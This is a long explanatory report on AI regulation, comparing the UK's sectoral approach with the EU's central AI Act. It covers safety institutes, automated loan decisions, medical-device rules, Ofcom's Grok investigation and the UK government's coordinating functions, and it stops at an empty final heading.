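# Sectoral and central approaches to AI regulation, and the role of national AI safety institutes

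## What the two approaches are and how they differ

AI regulation is the laws, official guidance and public bodies that governments use to control how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments organise it in two main ways. Under the sectoral approach, the regulators that already oversee banks, medicines or broadcasting also handle AI in their fields, using the laws they already enforce. Under the central approach, which lawyers also call horizontal regulation, a legislature makes rules specifically for AI that apply across fields. The United Kingdom is the usual example of the sectoral approach, and the European Union, with its AI Act of 2024, is that of the central approach.

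The UK has no dedicated AI law in force, so a bank that uses software to score loan applicants there answers to the same authorities as before. According to *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the two financial regulators' rulebooks cover consumer protection and how a firm develops and checks its models, and data protection law covers the applicants' personal details. Much the same rules would apply if the bank scored applicants with a spreadsheet. In the EU, the bank would also be subject to a statute written for AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to that statute, high-risk uses include credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applications or marks exams. The duties for these uses start in December 2027.

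The two approaches come from different views of what makes AI hard to regulate. The UK government set out its system in the 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which argues that risk depends on context. A chatbot poses different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice, and on this view the regulator who knows the field can best judge them. The Commission starts from the problem that it is often hard to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether they were treated fairly. Both observations are correct, since the harm AI can do varies by field but its opacity is much the same problem in all of them.

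No government relies wholly on one approach. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (2023), analysts compared the EU's draft law with China's separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic media, and concluded that neither model could stand on its own. A single law cannot spell out specific requirements for every application, and a pile of unconnected ones leaves companies and officials with a compliance mess. (They called the Chinese method "vertical". It is narrow, like sectoral regulation, but it consists of new rules made for AI, whereas the sectoral approach relies mostly on old ones.)

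### Uses, models and developers

Lawmakers and regulators must decide whether a rule applies to a use of AI, such as scoring loan applicants; to a model, the trained system that may underlie thousands of uses; or to a developer, the company that builds models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine these options for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The American bills they chose as examples show where each option runs into problems.

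HB 1709, a Texas bill of 2025, would have regulated AI according to its use. Developers, distributors and business users would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system's decisions could materially affect a person's access to banking, insurance, health care or a job. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this could be reasonable for a loan decision. But the bill counted any step with a material effect on the outcome as a "decision", so an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it selects who sees the advert. Use-based rules also place duties on people who may be unable to fulfil them. For example, a bank that builds its scoring tool on somebody else's general-purpose model has little chance of finding a flaw introduced during that model's training.

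Rules that apply to a model address the flaw at its source, but the legislature has to define which models they cover. The usual test is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute tracks capability closely and is fairly easy to measure and verify. A high threshold also spares small developers, because training runs of that size cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold is 10^25, above which a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk". The Commission can also add models that fall below it, according to *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from CeSIA.

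Training compute soon became a less reliable proxy for a model's capability. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the time it spent reasoning before each answer. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the bill's compute threshold. Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan asked, among other things, whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or the repeated part of a run that failed and restarted.

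One proposal would attach the rules to large developers rather than to models, for example to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and development. Regulators approve drugs product by product, which works because a drug maker can rarely do anything to make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. They supervise banks as institutions because a lapse inside a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A frontier developer is more like the bank, since it can lose an algorithmic secret to a foreign government or fail to vet a saboteur, and neither failure is a property of a model. This argument is persuasive for the five to ten American firms the proposal was meant for. But the proposal sets aside narrow systems, such as a purpose-built loan scorer, and a small firm that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would fall below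 the spending threshold, much as o1-mini fell below a compute threshold.

Whether rules apply to uses of AI or to models matters for the sectoral approach because sector regulators mostly deal with uses. No bank or medicines regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model as such. The UK government acknowledged this difficulty within a year. Its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), left uses to the existing regulators but made a case for later binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose systems. The EU put both kinds of rule into one statute. According to *AI Act*, a European Parliament research briefing, the statute regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

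### Regulators, coordinating bodies and safety institutes

A regulator has statutory powers, which are granted by legislation, to punish companies and give them orders they must legally obey. For example, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, can serve an enforcement notice on a firm whose AI system mishandles personal data.

A coordinating body advises regulators and helps them act consistently. In the UK, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum does this for four regulators but cannot issue fines. Its members are the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority, the competition authority and Ofcom, which oversees communications. RPC's *Part 1* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists the forum's projects, including a shared advice service for businesses and a prototype library of the four regulators' guidance.

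A safety institute tests and studies advanced AI and reports what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before and after release, with the developers' consent. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ.

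Suppose the bank's scoring tool uses a frontier model that leaks applicants' details when someone words a request in a certain way. AISI could discover the flaw and tell the developer. The forum could help the financial and data protection regulators give banks consistent instructions, but only the regulators could order the bank to stop.

Governments can also give these powers to a single body. The EU's AI Office evaluates models, as a safety institute does. It can also demand information, require corrections and fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

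### Who regulates, and how strictly

Whether AI regulation is sectoral or central is a separate question from how strict it is. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker United Kingdom* distinguishes binding rules from non-binding ones, and rules that cover one sector from rules that cover all. Light-touch regulation, with few binding duties and little prior approval, is possible under either approach. People easily take "sectoral" to mean lenient and "central" to mean strict because the UK has mostly paired existing regulators with soft guidance, while the EU has paired a central law with heavy duties.

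| | Strict | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Sectoral | Medical devices in Great Britain: a device that uses AI must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | UK regulators' guidance on AI, which applies five principles that have no statutory force |
| Central | The EU AI Act: nine banned practices and binding duties for high-risk uses | Japan's AI law of 2025: general duties to cooperate, with no penalties |

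The UK's sectoral approach is demanding in some areas and light in others. Although Parliament has passed no AI act, a British company that makes diagnostic software faces strict rules because medical devices can injure people, with or without AI. In the lighter areas, the government has added only non-binding guidance for AI, and existing law still applies. For example, a firm can ignore a regulator's advice on explaining AI decisions, but it must still comply with the data protection law behind that advice.

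A central AI law can demand little of businesses, as Japan's does. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), businesses that use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, and the state is to study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and respond with guidance and advice. None of the Act's four chapters sets a penalty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* treats the omission as deliberate, a way to encourage investment in a country where adoption has lagged. An outline from Japan's Cabinet Office presents the Act as working alongside existing legislation, so other statutes may still impose strict requirements on Japanese companies.

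The cells therefore hold examples, and a whole country rarely fits into one. The AI Act itself imposes no binding duties on minimal-risk AI systems, which are the majority. It also overlaps with sector law. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from the Council of the EU, amendments made that year let the Commission limit the Act's application where laws on medical devices, toys or lifts already contain similar AI requirements.

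### Before release or after harm, binding or voluntary

Some rules apply before a product is released, and others impose liability after it causes harm. SB 1047 combined the two. Developers would have had to submit safety plans showing how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If a developer failed to take reasonable care and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages. British law similarly combines both kinds of rule for AI-powered medical devices. A device must meet the regulations before it can be sold, and if it proves defective, its maker may owe compensation under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 or for negligence.

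Liability leaves a company free to choose its own precautions. It also depends on somebody being able to bring a case and win it, and on the company surviving to pay, which is doubtful for harms on the scale SB 1047 addressed. A copyright dispute in the autumn of 2026 concerned the difference between liability and prohibition. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in the country. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated. Rights holders generally enforce copyright by suing, so a developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit rather than a ban. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

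Rules that apply before an AI system is released can take effect before anyone is harmed, but someone must decide in advance what counts as adequate proof of safety. This has been slow in the EU, where standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules.

The remaining distinction is between binding duties and voluntary commitments. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, leading developers committed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. No British statute required this, and none does now. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and RPC's lawyers understood the planned bill as a way to give the existing commitments legal force, but no draft has appeared. Rough (2026) notes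 in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some regulations on AI safety, chiefly about illegal AI-generated content, and that they had not used the power by October. Narayan has said he will not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government now wants international agreement before dedicated domestic legislation, and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure that agreement.

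The British government may seek narrower powers sooner. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Such a power would make some of AISI's current requests to companies legally binding.

Some measures fall between binding and voluntary. Japanese law imposes a duty to cooperate but sets no penalty for breaching it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is optional, but companies can follow it to show that they meet compulsory duties.

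### Timeline, 2021 to November 2026

The EU dates come from the European Parliament's briefing and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Japanese date comes from White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*.

- 2021: The European Commission proposes an AI regulation based on levels of risk.
- March 2023: The UK government publishes its white paper, which leaves AI to existing regulators.
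- November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit and sets up its AI Safety Institute.
- February 2024: The UK government decides against a statutory duty on regulators for the time being.
- May 2024: Ten countries and the EU agree in Seoul to form a network for AI safety.
- 12 July 2024: The EU publishes the AI Act in its Official Journal.
- July 2024: The King's Speech promises requirements for developers of the most powerful models in the UK.
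- 2 February 2025: The AI Act's first bans begin to apply.
- February 2025: The UK renames its institute the AI Security Institute.
- 28 May 2025: Japan's parliament passes its AI law.
- 2 August 2025: The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models begins to apply.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, a package that includes changes to the AI Act.
- 27 July 2026: The amendments enter into force and move the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.
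- 2 August 2026: Most of the AI Act's other rules begin to apply, and enforcement starts.
- 12 October 2026: In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers undertake to consider reporting of serious AI incidents through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- 18 November 2026: The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, among them the lack of statutory access to models and of a power to halt deployment.

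## How existing regulators apply existing law to AI

A regulator applying existing law to AI starts from a harm rather than the technology. A statute must already forbid that harm or require companies to guard against it, and must give the regulator jurisdiction over the company responsible. The regulator usually publishes guidance on what it expects. If it suspects a breach, it investigates, and if it finds one, it can impose a sanction, such as a fine or an order to change the product.

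A company called Itai Tech ran a "nudification" site, where AI turned ordinary photographs of people into nude ones. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, requires services that publish pornography to keep children out with age checks. According to *AI regulation in the UK*, a survey of the regulators by the law firm Bird & Bird, Ofcom fined the company in November 2025 because it had no such checks. The fine was not for making nude pictures of people without their consent. A regulator can only enforce the duties in its statute, and these may not cover what people object to.

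Jurisdiction alone can take years to settle. In 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from photographs on the web. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it. The ICO won on this point at the Upper Tribunal in October 2025, but two months later Clearview got permission to take the case to the Court of Appeal.

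### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a UK bank lets a machine-learning model decide personal loan applications. The model estimates each applicant's chance of default from their income, spending, borrowing record and address, and refuses anyone above a set level of risk. No staff member looks at the applications. Financial regulation, data protection law and equality law all apply to a refusal, and a different authority enforces each.

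The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, has no separate rulebook for AI. In 2024 it told the government which of its existing rules matched the five principles in the 2023 white paper: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability. *The AI Revolution* (2026), a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists these rules. For safety, the FCA pointed to its rules on internal controls, outsourcing and resilience, so a bank has to keep an AI model under control even if it bought the model from a supplier. The Consumer Duty, which obliges firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers, covers both fairness and transparency. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for their parts of the business, so one of them will be answerable for the model. For contestability, the FCA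 pointed to its ordinary rules on handling complaints.

These rules are broad enough to cover the model, but they leave the bank to work out most of the detail. None of them sets a minimum accuracy or limits how far refusal rates may differ between groups of customers. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has said that the regulator will "not come after you every time something goes wrong" and that its concern is with "egregious failures that are not dealt with". Bird & Bird reported that the FCA had taken no enforcement action over AI by early 2026. That could be because firms are careful or because nobody has looked closely.

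Data protection law deals with the refusal more directly. Until February 2026, the UK's version of the GDPR broadly prohibited fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, with a few exceptions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the article containing that rule, Article 22, with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply to earlier decisions.

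The new rules cover a decision if it is significant and there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on the person. A refused loan should normally qualify, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The bank must then tell the applicant about the decision, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the result.

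The conditions are stricter if the model uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The bank then needs either the applicant's explicit consent, or both a contractual or legal need for the decision and a substantial public interest. A model that uses bank transactions could fall under this rule even if nobody intended it to, because payments to a clinic reveal something about a person's health.

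The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on the new articles, uses a refused loan as an example. The applicant might need to know which data the bank used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. Repeating the bank's privacy notice would not be enough. Whoever reviews the refusal should have the authority to change it, and should consider the original data and anything the applicant adds. Spot checks by staff do not count as human intervention, because the applicant has to be able to start the review. The bank must act on a request within a month, but can take two more months if the request is complex.

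The bank can avoid these duties by having a loan officer consider each case, with the freedom to overrule the model. The decision is then not solely automated and the four safeguards do not apply, although the applicant can still ask for a copy of their data. A dispute is therefore likely to be about whether the officer's involvement was meaningful. An officer who approves 200 recommendations a day and never changes one is probably not meaningfully involved in any of them, but the Act sets no number and lets ministers settle such questions by regulation.

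The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expects the code to carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). In August 2026 even the guidance was still a draft, so banks were applying the new articles without a settled interpretation of them.

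The Equality Act 2010 applies to lenders as it does to other service providers. Refusing people because of their race or sex is direct discrimination. A model is more likely to discriminate indirectly, by applying to everyone a criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. If a model's use of postcodes led it to refuse 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white ones, the lender would have to show that using postcodes is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad debts is a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about how much accuracy postcodes add and whether the lender could get it from a variable that disadvantages Black applicants less.

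Neither the FCA nor the ICO enforces the Equality Act. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate a bank and require a plan to put things right, but it cannot impose fines. Most cases depend on an individual willing to sue.

A rejected applicant has four main routes, and can use more than one of them:

| Route | What the applicant does | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Asks for an explanation and a human review | The reviewer can reverse the refusal |
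| Financial Ombudsman Service | Complains to the bank, then goes to the ombudsman if the bank rejects the complaint or takes more than eight weeks | A free decision, which binds the bank if the applicant accepts it. The ombudsman can award compensation but rarely tells a bank to lend |
| ICO | Complains that the bank mishandled personal data or withheld the safeguards | The ICO can order the bank to comply and can fine it, but does not award compensation |
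| County court | Sues for discrimination, normally within six months | Compensation, including for injury to feelings |

These routes work much better for a mistake in a single file, such as somebody else's debt, than for bias, which only appears when someone compares thousands of decisions. An applicant who knows about one refusal cannot tell whether people like them are refused twice as often as others. The Equality Act shifts the burden of proof to the bank once a claimant has shown facts from which a court could infer discrimination, but the bank holds most of those facts. Even the bank may lack some of them, because a bank that never asks applicants about their ethnicity cannot easily compare refusal rates between ethnic groups.

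### Medical devices

The loan applicant's remedies all come after the refusal, whereas a medical device has to meet its regulations before anyone can sell it.

In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose, such as a program that looks for tumours on scans, is very likely to be a device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. For riskier devices, an independent approved body has to check the manufacturer's evidence. Manufacturers of devices in the lowest class, Class I, which has often included AI software, can generally declare their own compliance. The MHRA proposes to move some of this software into higher classes, but Bird & Bird found no binding change for AI as of early 2026.

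The regulations were also not written for AI products that change after they are sold. A manufacturer finishes a hip implant before selling it, but may retrain a diagnostic model every few months, and each new version could perform differently from the one that passed the checks. One answer is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer states at the start which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new application. The MHRA has agreed guiding principles for such plans with the American and Canadian regulators and is preparing its own guidance. It also runs the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that uses real products to find where current methods of proving compliance fall short.

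The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest public record with AI devices. Most reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through a "De Novo" review instead, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in mid-2025, and about three quarters of them were for radiology. The UK appears to have no comparable count.

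The American figure is good evidence that a sector regulator can handle many AI products under a framework older than most of the technology. It is weaker evidence that the products are safe, because a 510(k) review compares a device with its predecessor and often involves no new clinical trial.

Both the British and the American rules also depend on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. A program sold to detect skin cancer is a medical device, but a general-purpose chatbot usually is not if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis, even if thousands of people show it photographs of their moles. Some of the strictest sector rules therefore do not cover what may be the most common medical use of AI.

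### Grok and the Online Safety Act

Definitions also determined how far Ofcom could go in the best-known British AI case of 2026. In early January, reports appeared that people were using Grok, a chatbot with an account on the social network X, to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI, Grok's developer, also offers it as a standalone service. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later.

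Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public page on the case, lists the duties at issue. X is a "user-to-user" service, the Online Safety Act's term for a service where users can encounter each other's content. Such a service must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content. It must take proportionate measures to keep them from seeing the worst kinds, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and remove such material swiftly once it knows of it. It must also assess the risks to children and use effective age checks to keep them from seeing pornography. For a breach, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to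 block it.

All of this concerns what people encounter on X, not the standalone Grok service. In an update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is in scope, the Act covers only part of what it produces. The Act generally covers an image that the chatbot makes without searching the internet only if users can share it with each other on the service, or if it is pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages.

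If a man asks Grok on X for a fake nude picture of a colleague and it appears in a public reply, X has legal duties about it. If he makes the same picture in a standalone app with no sharing feature and saves it to his phone, Ofcom can ask only whether the app checked that he was an adult. He may have committed a crime in both cases, since creating or requesting such an image became an offence on 6 February 2026, but prosecuting him does not make the company change its product.

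The ICO could reach further, because data protection law applies to anyone who processes personal data, which can include a model's developer. On 3 February 2026 it opened investigations into X and xAI (ICO, 2026). The investigations cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful images that use people's personal data. The ICO has not yet published a result.

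X reacted quickly. By 15 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). The threat of a large fine may have helped, but so may the public outcry. The formal case has moved more slowly. In October, Ofcom set aside the part about protecting children without making any findings. Its staff had noticed that accounts whose owners had not proved their age could still see some pornography behind X's age gates. X had fixed this fault, which was not directly connected to the Grok reports. The part about illegal content stayed open, and nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had issued neither a provisional decision nor a fine.

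Parliament changed the law in the meantime with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April. The government's factsheet on the Act lists a ban on making or supplying nudification tools, a ban on AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material, and a 48-hour limit for platforms to take down a reported intimate image. None of these measures puts standalone chatbots under Ofcom's supervision. To do that, ministers would have to use their power under the new Act to make regulations extending the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties to AI services. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says this power "only lays the groundwork" for regulating them.

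Ministers opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the culture department (DCMS) acknowledged that two chatbots posing a similar risk can have different protections in place. It asked which services the new duties should cover, and is considering image, video and audio generators and AI agents. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the government was asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap, and that it proposed a new category of AI services under Ofcom. The regulations are due in Parliament in 2027, so standalone chatbots will have had no duty to prevent illegal images for at least a year after the Grok reports.

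The new power also covers only illegal content and the use of AI services for certain serious crimes. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect children from some lawful material, such as posts that promote eating disorders, but ministers cannot use the new power to impose that duty on chatbots. They may be able to restrict children's use of chatbots under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law on the same day and lets them limit children's access to online services. The government had already consulted on minimum ages for chatbots.

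Ofcom had the staff, the powers and a recent statute, and it opened its case within days. But it could not act on identical images from two versions of the same chatbot, because the Act was written with search engines and social networks in mind.

### Where the law runs out

In other fields, no regulator has overall responsibility. *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, found that large parts of the economy had no regulator, or only an uneven set of regulators, to apply the government's five principles. No regulator monitors recruitment comprehensively, for example. Several bodies share responsibility for policing and education, and central government departments often have no direct regulator when they use AI to assess benefits or look for tax fraud. The law firm AWO added in a legal analysis for the institute that people often cannot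 enforce the rights they have, partly because they may never learn that an AI system was involved.

In recruitment, the ICO audited companies that make AI hiring tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics such as sex or race, and some inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity without their knowledge. Some had collected millions of profiles from job sites and social media. The ICO made about 300 recommendations and the companies accepted all of them, which suggests that a regulator can achieve a lot without fines. But the audits were voluntary, so the companies with most to hide could decline to take part. Because the ICO's remit is personal data, a tool that handles data lawfully but is bad at choosing candidates would also be largely outside it.

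Even in finance, some AI advice falls outside regulation. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to cash in a pension may receive what amounts to financial advice from a company that the FCA does not supervise. The House of Commons Treasury Committee listed unregulated advice from AI search engines as a risk in its January 2026 report on AI in finance. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned and published that July, recommended examining where the boundary of regulation should be.

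Overlapping remits can also create conflicting demands. The bank has to satisfy the FCA about customer outcomes and the ICO about personal data, and may have to defend its model in court under the Equality Act. Recording applicants' ethnicity would let the bank test for indirect discrimination, but it would also create a store of sensitive data that the bank must justify and protect. When the financial regulators asked for views on AI in 2022, respondents asked for examples of good practice, frequent updates to guidance and better coordination between regulators. They did not want a legal definition of AI or new obligations specific to it.

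The most important gap for general-purpose models is that a regulator may have authority over the company that uses a model but not the company that built it. If a flaw in an American developer's model leads the bank's scoring tool to underrate people with foreign names, the FCA can make the bank stop using the tool. But it has no general authority over the developer, which may supply the same model to twenty other lenders.

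Data protection law applies to some developers, but they can dispute which duties they have. The ICO's recruitment audits found that several AI providers had wrongly classed themselves as "processors", which handle data on a client's instructions, and had used vague contracts to avoid the heavier responsibilities of a "controller".

Competition law also limits which AI deals a regulator can examine. The Competition and Markets Authority opened merger investigations into five deals between large technology companies and AI developers, and in four of them concluded that it lacked jurisdiction to examine the deal in depth. Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, for instance, met neither the test for the target's turnover nor the test for share of supply. The law firm Bird & Bird thinks a test that Parliament added in 2024 might have given the authority jurisdiction over that partnership.

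The Treasury Committee's report was the sharpest official criticism of how regulators apply existing rules to AI in finance. The MPs concluded that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by taking a "wait and see" approach. They wrote that firms had "little practical clarity on how to apply existing rules to their AI usage". They wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for. They also called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties".

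In their April replies, the regulators rejected this description of their approach and pointed to the monitoring and testing they already did. They still took the recommendations forward. The FCA promised more guidance, and both it and the Bank set out plans for stress tests and scenario exercises. The promise of guidance was a larger concession than the tone of the replies suggested, because the committee's main complaint was that firms could not tell what the existing rules required.

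The Mills Review also found that firms needed more clarity about the rulebook, especially as AI becomes more autonomous. It recommended no new AI-specific regulation because it judged the existing framework a sound basis for supervision. But it asked the FCA to consider whether the regulator needs new powers to address system-wide risks that can't be captured by supervising one firm at a time. For example, if many banks relied on one model, they could all make the same mistake at once, even if each had followed the rules.

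The critical third parties regime comes closest to giving British financial regulators authority over suppliers. It lets them set requirements for companies whose failure could threaten financial stability. The Treasury made the first designations in July 2026, but an industry adoption plan delivered to the government that month still recommended assessing whether significant AI providers should be designated. If a model developer were designated, regulators would directly supervise the resilience of its services, such as their ability to withstand an outage or a cyberattack, but this would do little for an applicant rejected by a reliable but biased model.

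## How central functions coordinate many regulators

Regulators that each apply their own law to AI can miss problems that none of them is responsible for, give companies conflicting instructions, or all hire specialists to study the same question. Central functions are the tasks a government performs for all regulators to avoid these failures, such as assessing risks that cross sectors and looking for gaps in the law.

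The UK set out its approach in the March 2023 white paper, starting from the five principles that the FCA later matched to its own rules. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, where appropriate, how it reaches decisions. Systems should not discriminate unfairly or undermine anyone's legal rights. Someone should be accountable for each system, and people it harms should be able to contest the outcome.

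Ministers addressed these principles to regulators rather than to companies. Ofqual, the exams regulator, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, would each work out what fairness required in their own field. The central functions were supposed to keep the regulators' answers consistent.

### No legal duty to follow the principles

The government also asked for views on a statutory duty requiring regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. A regulator under such a duty must consider the principles when making decisions, and a court can intervene if the regulator ignores them. The duty does not require the regulator to reach any particular result or give it new powers over companies.

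Many respondents saw benefits in a statutory duty. In February 2024 the UK government nevertheless kept the principles non-statutory, saying it was still establishing its approach and needed to be able to adapt it. It promised to reconsider after reviewing regulators' plans and powers. That was reasonable for a year or two, but a regulator short of money will put its legal duties ahead of principles it may lawfully ignore.

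Many British regulators have had a statutory duty to consider economic growth since 2017, and the government plans to strengthen it through the Regulating for Growth Bill. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the change is meant to give growth more weight in decisions without undermining regulators' core objectives, such as safety. Ministers would issue steers for each sector on how to apply the duty, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan progress report* (2026). If Parliament agrees, regulators will have a stronger legal reason to consider growth when they assess an AI product, but they will still have no legal reason to consider the five AI principles as such.

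### What became of each function

JD Supra's *The UK's new AI proposals* summarises the white paper's timetable. The government would respond to the consultation within six months, agree with partner organisations within a year on how to deliver the first functions, and later publish a draft register of AI risks. The response took more than ten months. In it, the government assigned most of the work to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A general election followed five months later.

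| Function | Who took it on | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the framework | DSIT | DSIT promised to consult on measures of success in spring 2024, but seems never to have published an evaluation |
| Cross-sector risk assessment | A new team in DSIT with expertise in data science, engineering, economics and law | DSIT planned a risk register for the whole economy, but seems never to have published it |
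| Horizon scanning | The Government Office for Science and, for advanced models, AISI | Scenarios for AI in 2030; AISI's research continues |
| Coordinating regulators | DSIT and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Guidance on the principles in February 2024. A steering committee was due that spring, with little public sign of it since |
| Support for innovators | The forum, later joined by the Regulatory Innovation Office | A pilot advice service, a prototype library of guidance and plans for sandboxes |
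| Education and public trust | DSIT, with the AI Standards Hub and the trade body techUK | Guides to technical standards and a catalogue of methods for checking AI systems |
| International alignment | DSIT and AISI, and since July 2026 the Cabinet Office | The 2023 summit and a campaign for an international agreement in 2027 |

The functions that help companies have lasted better than the ones that look for risks. One likely reason is that users complain when an advice service closes, whereas few people outside government would notice if a risk register were missing. AISI has taken over part of the risk work, but it tests advanced models, so its results do not show whether hiring tools or benefits software are causing harm across the economy.

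The loss of the register was more serious, because the government had described it as a "single source of truth" for regulators and departments and intended it to reveal risks that fell between regulators' remits. DSIT also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers. The most systematic public list of gaps since then is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's list of ten, published in November 2026, which concerns frontier AI. The committee also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new legislation will work together. The central functions were set up in 2023 to provide much the same thing.

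International alignment has changed since the white paper, where it mostly meant keeping British rules compatible with those of other countries so that companies could trade. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, told his party's conference that he wanted a "new global code" for AI, as Breese reported. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). No British statute yet contains that commitment.

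### Plans, money and staff

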